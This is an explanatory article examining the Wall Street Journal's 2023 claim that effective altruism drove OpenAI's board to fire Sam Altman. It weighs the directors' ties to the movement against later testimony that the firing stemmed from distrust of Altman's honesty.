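# The Wall Street Journal on effective altruism and the firing of Sam Altman in November 2023

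## What did the Wall Street Journal report about effective altruism and OpenAI?

The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, and he had the job back by the following Wednesday. That Wednesday, Wall Street Journal reporters Robert McMillan and Deepa Seetharaman (2023) published *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*, a long feature connecting the episode to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of the movement treats catastrophe from advanced AI as a leading priority. McMillan and Seetharaman presented the firing as a sign of the movement's influence and Altman's return as a sign of the limits of that influence.

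### OpenAI's board and the five days

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk among its founders. By 2019 its leaders had realised that the research would need very large sums of money, and, as Fortune (2023) recounted, they created a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors could earn. The nonprofit kept control through a wholly owned company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit business. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* described this structure as still in place in September 2025. Microsoft pledged $1 billion around the time of the 2019 change and invested far more in January 2023, but had no seat on the board.

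OpenAI's nonprofit board decided who ran the company. The directors were responsible to the mission that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a single system as smart as any person) should benefit all of humanity, and had no duty to maximise shareholders' returns.

The board had six members at the start of November 2023. Altman, Brockman (the board's chair) and Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors, who held no equity in the company, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had stepped down from the board earlier that year (Fortune, 2023). Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* said that the membership had arguably tilted away from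 corporate interests by the time the board acted. A majority required four votes, so the independent directors could not remove Altman unless an insider joined them.

The events ran as follows:

- Friday 17 November: the board announced that Altman was out, named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive and took the chairmanship from Brockman. In its statement, which OpenAI (2023) published, the board gave as its reason that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman quit later that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*.
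- Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 November: the two sides negotiated over a possible return and failed to agree. Late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman. More than 500 employees had by then threatened to follow, as Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* reported that day. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, wrote in a post reproduced in The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023) that he deeply regretted taking part.
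- Tuesday 21 November: talks resumed, and late in the evening, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to come back. D'Angelo kept a board seat. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost theirs.
- Wednesday 22 November: most of the United States woke to the news of Altman's return, and the Journal put the feature online.

OpenAI announced a new structure in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity is called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of a public benefit corporation and still appoints that corporation's directors.

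### What effective altruism is, and how part of it came to AI

Effective altruism developed around Oxford in the late 2000s and later gained a large following in Silicon Valley. Its adherents ask where a fixed sum of money or number of working years would help most. They compare problems by their size, how few people already work on them, and how much additional effort would help. Many of the early answers were in global health, such as bed nets against malaria, where trials could show what a donation bought.

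Effective altruists moved from bed nets to AI by making the same comparison. With eight billion people alive, a programme that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and vastly more if you also count the people who would otherwise never be born, as many effective altruists do. During the 2010s a growing number of them concluded that advanced AI was among the more likely causes of such a catastrophe and that hardly anyone was working to prevent it. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker close to the movement, funded research on the problem and gave OpenAI $30 million.

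Many effective altruists never took up AI and still give to global health or animal welfare, and there are many people who worry about AI but have no connection to the movement.

By late 2023 the movement also had a bad reputation. Its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had run the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and a jury convicted him of fraud two weeks before the board fired Altman. That association was already shaping coverage of OpenAI before the Journal's article appeared. On 20 November, Fortune (2023) compared "the two Sams" and pointed to ties between effective altruism and two of the directors, McCauley and Toner. The Journal article, by McMillan and Seetharaman, ran on the front page and included much more reporting on the surrounding industry.

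### The case about the firing

The feature ran under several headlines. In the online headline of 22 November, "a Fervent Belief" had split Silicon Valley and fuelled the blowup at OpenAI. In the print edition of Friday 24 November, "a Fervent Belief" became the milder "a Philosophy". A library database lists the online article of the same date under a third headline, which names the movement, as McMillan and Seetharaman (2023), *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley*. Both online versions used the word "fueled" to link the belief, or the movement, to the blowup. The subheading made the same link and described the movement's view as being that AI development must slow down. Editors usually write headlines and subheadings, and these were more definite than the reporting beneath them.

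McMillan and Seetharaman based the piece on more than 50 interviews. That is a lot of reporting, but the number covers the whole account of effective altruism in the AI industry, and the part about the boardroom is short. It comes to four items:

- Anonymous sources described a clash between Altman and Sutskever over AI safety issues that "mirrored" the concerns of effective altruism.
- McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that houses effective altruist projects.
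- Toner's employer, the Georgetown centre, had funding from a philanthropy devoted to the movement's causes.
- Sutskever, McCauley and Toner supplied three of the four votes against Altman.

The first item matters most because it is the only one about a reason for the firing, but "mirrored" describes only a weak connection. A dispute can mirror a movement's concerns even if nobody involved belongs to the movement or is acting on its behalf. OpenAI had raised the same concerns itself. Four months before the firing, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), its post announcing a new safety team, warned that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". If the company said this publicly, an argument about it between the chief executive and the chief scientist reveals little about effective altruism. They might have been arguing about how fast to go, or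 about how many chips the safety researchers should get.

The second and third items concern the documented affiliations of McCauley and Toner. These affiliations make it plausible that both knew the movement's arguments and took them seriously, but they don't show how either reasoned about Altman. The feature included nothing from the directors themselves on that question.

The feature also did not name D'Angelo, although the board's statement of 17 November had listed him among the four remaining directors. Without his vote, only three of the six directors would have supported the firing, and Altman would have kept his job. Anyone who explains the firing through effective altruism has to either show that D'Angelo shared that outlook or accept that a director could vote the same way for other reasons. By leaving him out, the reporters avoided that choice and made the board look simpler than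 it was.

McMillan and Seetharaman mentioned the board's finding about candour only in passing and did not examine what Altman might have failed to tell the directors, though the board had given the public almost nothing to examine. Its statement contained no example of a lack of candour, and the directors stayed largely silent during the five days. Reporters on deadline had a one-line accusation to work with, while the pattern of affiliations with effective altruism was visible.

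The "influence" the feature alleged could mean at least three things. One is that effective altruist money and networks help explain who sat on the board, and McCauley's and Toner's affiliations are evidence for this. Another is that the directors fired Altman because they wanted AI development slowed. The subheading suggests this, but the only support for it is the anonymous account of the clash. The third is that concern about AI risk made the directors judge Altman's candour more strictly than an ordinary board would have. This is compatible with everything McMillan and Seetharaman found, but the feature could hardly establish it without reporting on the candour question.

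### The wider claims

Most of the feature was about the industry. McMillan and Seetharaman wrote that OpenAI had been formed in part on the principles of effective altruism. The abstract in the library database omits "in part", which makes the claim stronger than the reporters' own. Even their weaker claim is hard to verify. The founders' stated aim, AI that benefits everyone, overlaps with what effective altruists wanted, and both Altman and Musk had spoken of grave dangers from AI. But Open Philanthropy's grant dates from 2017, two years after the founding, so it shows the movement backing an existing laboratory. OpenAI replied in the feature that effective altruism was not one of its values, but that reply described the company in 2023, when it had good reason to distance itself from the movement, and does not settle what motivated its founders in 2015.

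The Journal reported that after Google merged its two AI units, DeepMind and Google Brain, earlier in 2023, their staff split over the place of effective altruism's ideas. This is useful context for a story about Silicon Valley, but it has no bearing on why four OpenAI directors voted to fire Sam Altman.

The feature's most substantial claim, and the one about which the most has come out since, was that effective altruism had drawn effort at OpenAI away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and towards the superalignment team. OpenAI had announced the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, another OpenAI researcher. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. In the announcement,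 OpenAI described the work as additional to its existing efforts against misuse, bias and disinformation. It also said researchers from other teams would be joining, so it is quite possible that some people moved away from other work.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, all of whom said that it never got close to that share. The team received a much smaller allocation in the company's quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

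Part of the trouble was that OpenAI never defined the promise clearly. The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. A New Yorker investigation in April 2026, summarised by Tech Brew, put the actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That fits the early years of the last schedule, but OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 before the later years, in May 2024. This was ten months after announcing the team, and in the week that Sutskever and Leike left.

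(Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave a later date when she testified in Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawsuit against the company. As The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported, Campbell recalled hearing at the end of 2024 that both her own AGI Readiness Team and the superalignment team were to go. Kahn was writing within days of the superalignment team's end, and his date is probably the better one.)

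These findings undercut the feature's picture of resources flowing to the movement's favoured cause, at least for computing power. OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power, which in November 2023 looked like a measure of how far such worries had spread inside the company, but the team meant to receive it was having its requests turned down. Five of Kahn's sources said that access got worse after the firing, when the team lost Sutskever, the one member with enough standing to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had been there from the start.

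## How close were the directors to effective altruism, and who blamed the movement?

Two of the four directors who voted to fire Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had long and well-documented ties to effective altruism. The other two, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, shared some of the movement's worries about AI, but there is little evidence that either belonged to it.

### The four directors

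Toner's involvement began in Australia with EA Melbourne, a local group. In 2014 she argued that effective altruism was better thought of as a question, about how to do the most good with the resources you have, than as an ideology. She later worked at Open Philanthropy as a senior research analyst, advising policymakers and grant-makers on AI policy. She then lived in Beijing as a research affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) before joining Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where she was director of strategy in 2023. The Daily Beast put Open Philanthropy's donations to the Georgetown centre at nearly $100 million and noted that Toner had spoken several times at the movement's conferences.

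The Daily Beast also guessed that Toner had directed a large part of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk. It based this on a profile describing her part in scaling up grants from $10 million to more than $200 million a year, which doesn't show who chose the grants.

When McCauley voted to fire Altman, she was on the British board of Effective Ventures, formerly the Centre for Effective Altruism, alongside William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement. Board members of a charity share legal responsibility for running it, so this tied her more closely to the movement than attending conferences or agreeing with a book would. According to the Daily Beast, she and Toner also both sat on GovAI's board.

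D'Angelo is much harder to connect to effective altruism. The news site Semafor counted him among three directors with "deep ties" to the movement, and the journalist Garrison Lovely examined its reasons in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, and sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Semafor added that he had repeatedly echoed the movement's concerns about AI, but gave no link or example. The Facebook and Asana connections are ordinary business ones. D'Angelo was Facebook's chief technology officer from 2006 to 2008, and would have known Moskovitz, a co-founder, regardless of their views on charity.

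Lovely also counted names on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. None of the long-time effective altruists Lovely asked thought that D'Angelo was one. Counting forum mentions is a crude method that would miss a private donor, for example, but the result is consistent with everything else known about D'Angelo.

In May 2023, D'Angelo signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sutskever, Mira Murati and Altman also signed it. D'Angelo's signature is decent evidence that he took the risk of extinction seriously, but signing doesn't distinguish the directors who fired Altman from Altman himself.

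Sutskever had long believed that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Writing for Fortune, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, could not establish whether he officially belonged to the movement. Roberts repeated a story from The Atlantic that Sutskever had commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, one that does not meet human objectives, and set it on fire. The story shows how strongly he felt about the subject, but not that he was a member. Semafor described his views as "generally sympathetic" to effective altruism. Lovely objected that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking had also worried about superintelligent machines, and would count as sympathisers by the same test.

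### The grant and the board seat

The clearest case of the movement's money affecting the board is the grant to OpenAI that Open Philanthropy (2017) announced in March 2017. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join the board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and less from the research it funded. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI and already working at the research frontier, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. If such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue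 for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy answered with the larger proposal. A participant in the EA Forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* said that Altman was relaxed about inviting Open Philanthropy to join in and did not seem to be selling a seat to close a deal. According to an account in the thread, Karnofsky used the position to keep safety and governance on the agenda and to encourage the other leaders to spend time on them. It is hard to say how much difference this made, as is acknowledged in the same account.

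The people involved in the arrangement also had personal ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She later worked at OpenAI while Karnofsky, by then her husband, sat on the board. He left in 2021 because of her role in founding Anthropic, a rival AI company, according to *Why doesn't EA denounce OpenAI?*, another post on the forum.

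Toner then took Karnofsky's place, as the Daily Beast pointed out. The terms that Open Philanthropy published mentioned only Karnofsky, its director, and gave it no right to pick a successor, though some commentators have guessed that he recommended Toner, its former analyst. In an interview quoted in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Karnofsky described the purchase as a board seat "for a few years". By November 2023 the three years of funding were long over and nobody on the board worked for Open Philanthropy.

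### OpenAI's denial

Days before the firing, the technology site VentureBeat asked OpenAI about its directors and effective altruism. The board was in the news because it had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences covered only technology developed before then. A spokesperson replied, "None of our board members are effective altruists." *OpenAI’s board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023), Fanatical Futurist's repost of VentureBeat's article, gives the rest of the answer, which was that the outside directors' dealings with the movement concerned AI safety or served "to offer the perspective of someone not closely involved in the group".

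That last phrase is very hard to reconcile with McCauley's position at Effective Ventures. The Daily Beast considered the denial debunked, and Lovely called it "bullshit" in Obsolete. People inside the movement didn't accept it either. The post *Why doesn't EA denounce OpenAI?* counted "at least two committed EAs" on the board before the firing, and a commenter in *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle*, a thread about the settlement, described Toner and McCauley as "senior EAs".

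Read narrowly, the spokesperson's denial was not simply wrong. Effective altruism has no membership roll, and some people who work in its organisations avoid the label. Anyone who agreed with Toner's 2014 argument could spend a career on the question and still decline the label. The denial was probably true of D'Angelo. VentureBeat had listed him with Toner and McCauley as "tied" to the movement, without explaining how.

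In a separate article on the boardroom dispute, the Journal reported that even before the firing, OpenAI's leaders and employees were increasingly worried about the press painting them as "a bunch of effective altruists". Executives took up the problem on the messaging service Slack two days before the firing, and Sutskever was in the channel. One of them argued that OpenAI should distance itself further from the movement.

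### How the explanation spread

The explanation was circulating within hours of the board's announcement. That Friday, people on the EA Forum were pointing out that two of the four remaining directors had ties to the movement, and reporting a furious reaction on Twitter.

The best-known suggestion that effective altruism was to blame came from Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Armstrong posted that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue. ("Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult for people who want AI to develop more slowly.) His claim was conditional, and nothing in it suggests he knew about the board's deliberations. Roberts quoted it in Fortune on 20 November as an example of finger-pointing, and added that it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed.

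Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm was an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' effective altruism unconditionally. In an essay for The Information, he called it their "religion" and argued that their misuse of it could have set back the benefits of AI for the whole world. OpenAI's collapse would have hurt his firm badly. That doesn't make him wrong, but like Armstrong, he was inferring the directors' motives from outside.

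The Daily Beast's opinion piece was just as certain. It presented the firing as ideological, with a "tiny group of doomsayers" expelling a heretic, and claimed that all the remaining directors had links to the movement. It described Toner's and McCauley's links and Sutskever's fears about AI, but never mentioned D'Angelo. It also cited alarming remarks by Emmett Shear, who had no vote on the firing.

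Semafor instead complained that the movement's people were inexperienced and insular and had therefore botched the job. Lovely replied that D'Angelo and Sutskever, half of those who voted for the firing, held senior posts at multi-billion-dollar companies they had co-founded. It would be odd if two effective altruists had made them act as if they were inexperienced. Lovely also noted that Semafor's article drew a parallel with Sam Bankman-Fried without disclosing that he had once been Semafor's largest outside investor, providing $10 million of the $25 million it raised before launch.

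The Economist's *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* described a broader divide in the industry between "doomers", who think unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence and want stricter regulation, and "boomers", who play down that danger and stress progress. According to the article, effective altruism influenced many of the doomers. This is a reasonable sketch of the argument, but Altman fits neither side neatly, since he had signed the extinction statement and was also selling the technology as fast as anyone.

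Altman's camp has promoted the explanation too. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Chris Lehane, a political strategist who advises Altman, has insisted that the firing was a coup by rogue effective altruists. If Lehane is right, OpenAI was badly wrong when it told VentureBeat that the board had no effective altruists. The explanation helped Altman by shifting attention from his honesty to the directors' beliefs.

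Lehane's remarks are evidence of a publicity effort, but they don't show that McMillan and Seetharaman relied on it. Some commentators have nonetheless concluded that Altman's allies invented or spread the whole story. The reporters did not name their sources for the clash between Altman and Sutskever, so those sources could have included allies of Altman or former employees with no stake in the outcome. The reporters also didn't need a publicist to suggest the subject, because by 22 November they could have picked it up from VentureBeat, Fortune, Khosla or the many people discussing it on Twitter.

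### Reactions inside the movement

Effective altruists disagreed about how much of the blame to accept. On the EA Forum, one commenter called the firing "a disaster for EA" and wanted the two directors to either explain themselves or admit a mistake and resign. Another compared it to the Bankman-Fried case, saying effective altruists had again gained control of billions of dollars and behaved irresponsibly. Others replied that nobody yet knew the board's reasons, that Sutskever had probably initiated the firing, and that the directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than its valuation.

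After the settlement, members argued in the thread *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle* over whether the post's title should say that "EAs are out" of the board. One member maintained that "we at least were the good guys", because a chief executive shouldn't control the board that oversees him, but added that "We have much to learn". Critics found the title tribal because it implied that the movement wanted its own people on the board, when any director willing to resist commercial pressure would do. The poster changed the title after learning that Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary and a new director, had said he agreed with some of the movement's arguments. A defender of the original wording argued that Toner and McCauley's performance at OpenAI mattered to the movement because they also helped to govern effective altruist organisations.

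Some of the self-criticism went back to 2017. One commenter thought the movement had given Altman money and credibility in exchange for a board seat without good grounds for trusting him, and had then mostly refrained from criticising the company. A later comment, in *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, rejected the idea of an effective altruist coup but accepted blame for how many people believed in one. The commenter said the coup had become a "cached explanation", one that people repeat without checking, and considered this avoidable, self-inflicted harm by a movement that is bad at explaining itself. These are individual comments, and without a poll they don't show what most effective altruists thought.

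### Selection, standards and motive

The directors' ties to effective altruism are direct evidence that the movement helped shape who sat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's grant put Karnofsky on the board, and Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, succeeded him. OpenAI's spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company chose directors partly for their perspective on AI safety, and in the late 2010s effective altruism was one of the main places to find people who had one. Many of the staff in OpenAI's safety camp were also early adherents of the movement, according to *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of the company. But the movement's influence explains only the choice of Toner and perhaps McCauley, not the other four directors.

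Toner's and McCauley's backgrounds also make it plausible that the directors were stricter about Altman's candour because they worried about AI. If you believe a company's product could kill everyone, a chief executive who misleads you looks more dangerous than he would at an ordinary company. But a list of former employers can't show that this worry affected the directors' judgment. For that, we would need to know what they thought Altman had concealed and whether they connected it to safety.

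The directors' ties to effective altruism are weakest as evidence that their motive was to slow AI down. Effective altruists had funded OpenAI, worked there and recommended it to others as a good place to work on safety, and had not generally treated it as something to stop. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it expected continuing progress in AI to be good for society overall.

Closeness to the movement also did not predict which side a director took. In *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, a March 2026 Journal article, Hagey reported that Greg Brockman had become interested in some of the movement's ideas through Karnofsky, while visiting the house Karnofsky shared with the Amodeis. Brockman resigned in protest at the firing. D'Angelo, whom nobody on the EA Forum had ever mentioned, voted to fire Altman.

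## Why did the board fire Altman?

Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever have all testified that they voted to fire Altman mainly because they didn't trust him to tell the truth. Some of the misrepresentations they accuse him of concerned safety reviews, so worry about AI also played a part. But none of them says in the reported testimony that they wanted to slow down AI development.

### From Sutskever's doubts to the vote

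Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the firing, according to his testimony for Musk v. Altman on 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He wouldn't call this planning, because for most of that time he didn't think it could be done. He was waiting until the board's majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left. He couldn't remember which ones, but he probably meant the three who stepped down earlier in 2023.

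He then took his concerns about Altman's management to Toner. The two had not talked often that year, and he had seen little of McCauley outside board meetings. In a deposition that lawyers played to the jury, Toner also called this conversation the starting point, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom.

After further discussions, the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He thought the request had most likely come from Adam D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots, though it might have come from all three of them. If his memory is right, D'Angelo, the one independent director with no known ties to effective altruism, prompted the memo.

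The memo was 52 pages long. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati. Sutskever sent it only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions go away. He testified that he thought the right response was to fire Altman. He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Greg Brockman.

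Toner had described the same weeks in a May 2024 interview with The TED AI Show. She said that in October 2023, two executives began telling the directors things they had not felt comfortable sharing before. She didn't name them, but Sutskever and Murati fit the description. The executives described a toxic atmosphere and "psychological abuse", said that Altman was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI, and saw no point in giving him more feedback. The directors talked it over for several weeks and told almost nobody except their lawyers, since they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out.

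### The reasons the directors gave

The board's statement of 17 November 2023 gave only Altman's lack of candour as the reason. According to Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*, an unnamed source told Bloomberg that Altman and the board had also disagreed about commercialisation, safety and the speed of development. The Information reported that Sutskever had told staff that Altman's behaviour undermined the board's ability to supervise AI development, which is closer to the official reason.

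Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, rejected the first version on 20 November. Shear (2023) wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, that it had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have accepted without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reprinted his post the same day, two days before the Journal's feature came out.

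Shear's denial is limited evidence. He had heard the reasons from the people who had just hired him, and the word "specific" does not rule out a general worry about trusting Altman with dangerous technology. But directors who wanted to slow the company down would hardly have recruited a chief executive by promising to back its products.

Toner gave the first detailed examples in her 2024 interview. She said the directors had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said that he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes on several occasions, which made it almost impossible to know whether those processes worked. She conceded that Altman could innocently explain any single case, but said that after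 years of this, all four directors who voted to fire him had concluded that they couldn't believe him. According to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), she also dismissed speculation that some technical advance had frightened the board.

She told the jury much the same in May 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying that there was "no single cause" but a pattern involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. In her deposition, McCauley listed similar "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders, some of whom said that others were copying Altman's dishonesty. The Mendocino Voice reported that she also said doubts about the board's control over the business were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were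 going to get a lot higher".

Toner and McCauley have had years to settle on an account, and a lack of candour is easier to defend than ideology as a reason for firing Altman. Sutskever's memo is better evidence because he wrote it before the firing and meant only three people to read it. Its first accusation is that Altman lied.

Shivon Zilis, who had left the board months before the vote, made one of the same complaints. She testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the directors. She had also worried about a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness. Still, she sent Altman a supportive message after the firing.

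### The Journal's second account

In March 2025 the Journal published a very different explanation from the one in its 2023 feature. Keach Hagey's article, *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, came from her forthcoming book about Altman and drew on dozens of interviews with insiders. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, covers its findings in detail.

Several of the complaints about Altman concern ordinary management. He had promised both Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that they could direct the company's research. Months of work were lost as a result, and according to Hagey, this was when Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman. Sutskever said in his deposition that Altman had told the two men conflicting things about how the company would be run, and that he regarded this as lying. Murati complained that Brockman,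 who reported to her, went over her head to Altman whenever they disagreed. After she raised such problems with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she wouldn't share her feedback with the board.

McMillan and Seetharaman had relied on affiliations and anonymous sources. Hagey, writing 16 months later, after people had started to talk, reported what Altman had allegedly said, to whom, and who contradicted him.

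Effective altruism appears most prominently in the opening scene of Hagey's article, where investor Peter Thiel warns Altman at a dinner that "AI safety people" could destroy the company. According to The Decoder, Altman dismissed the warning by pointing to Musk's departure in 2018. Mowshowitz, who sides firmly with the directors, complained that readers who stopped early would mistake Thiel's theory for the article's conclusion. In *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Al-Sibai concluded from the article that power struggles were the main cause.

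OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about two of Hagey's sentences at his deposition. He confirmed that he had been waiting for the right board dynamics, but denied having expected employees to cheer the firing. He said he had thought they wouldn't feel strongly either way.

### Safety reviews and Toner's paper

Three of the incidents involved the safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review new models and features before release.

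According to Hagey, Altman told the directors that this safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner checked and found that it had approved only one.

The second incident took place in India, where Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, reported that McCauley learned of the test when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Since Microsoft ran the test, the complaint against Altman was that he had not told the board about it.

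The third concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Altman allegedly told Murati that the legal department had said the model didn't need to go before the safety board. The company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, denied saying so. Sutskever put this in the memo under a heading about lying to Murati. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further and contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review.

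Toner's writing caused a separate dispute. In October 2023 CSET, her research centre at Georgetown, published a paper she co-wrote on "costly signals", meaning promises or actions that the sender can't back down from without some loss. In a case study of AI companies, Toner and her co-authors praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic for holding back its model Claude until another company had released something similar. They contrasted this restraint with the rush that ChatGPT appeared to have set off.

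Altman was unhappy about the paper, which came out while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. According to Hagey, he told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board over it, though McCauley had not said that. Toner said that the paper's substance had nothing to do with the firing. It mattered to her that Altman had lied to other directors to try to get her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

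The paper praises a company for waiting, which is the closest thing to evidence that a director wanted AI companies to move more slowly. But Sutskever, whose vote the independent directors needed, testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member and that he had at one point supported removing Toner.

Mowshowitz suggests that safety and effective altruism mattered mainly through their effect on Altman. He thinks Altman feared a takeover by safety advocates and therefore tried to force Toner out, which gave the directors another reason to distrust him. This is speculation about Altman's motives, though it would explain why he reacted so strongly to an academic paper.

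### Altman's side, and the verdict

Altman told the jury on 12 May 2026 that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that, under cross-examination, he accepted that people he had done business with had called him a liar. These general answers don't explain the safety approvals or what he said about McCauley.

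Eddy's questions to Sutskever did more for Altman's defence, because they showed that much of the memo was hearsay. Sutskever had written that Altman was pushed out of the start-up incubator Y Combinator for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He hadn't spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo either, and didn't know whether the safety board had reviewed the model. Checking with the people named in the memo "didn't occur to me", he said, because he fully believed Murati.

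That is a serious weakness in a document meant to end someone's career. It is less damaging where the source was Murati herself, and her own testimony supported the broad accusation. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she described Altman telling one person one thing and the next person the opposite, and said he was at times deceptive with her. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view about GPT-4 Turbo, he said no, but he had learned to treat second-hand reports as a reason to investigate further. He still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had little to gain by standing by the memo.

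Murati had supplied most of the evidence and thought Altman was deceptive, but she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive.

The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar view after reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people for OpenAI's new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development", the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It also found that the directors' statement of 17 November had given their reasons accurately. WilmerHale faulted them for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It concluded that they had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct did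 not require it. Sutskever agreed that they had rushed, and blamed their inexperience.

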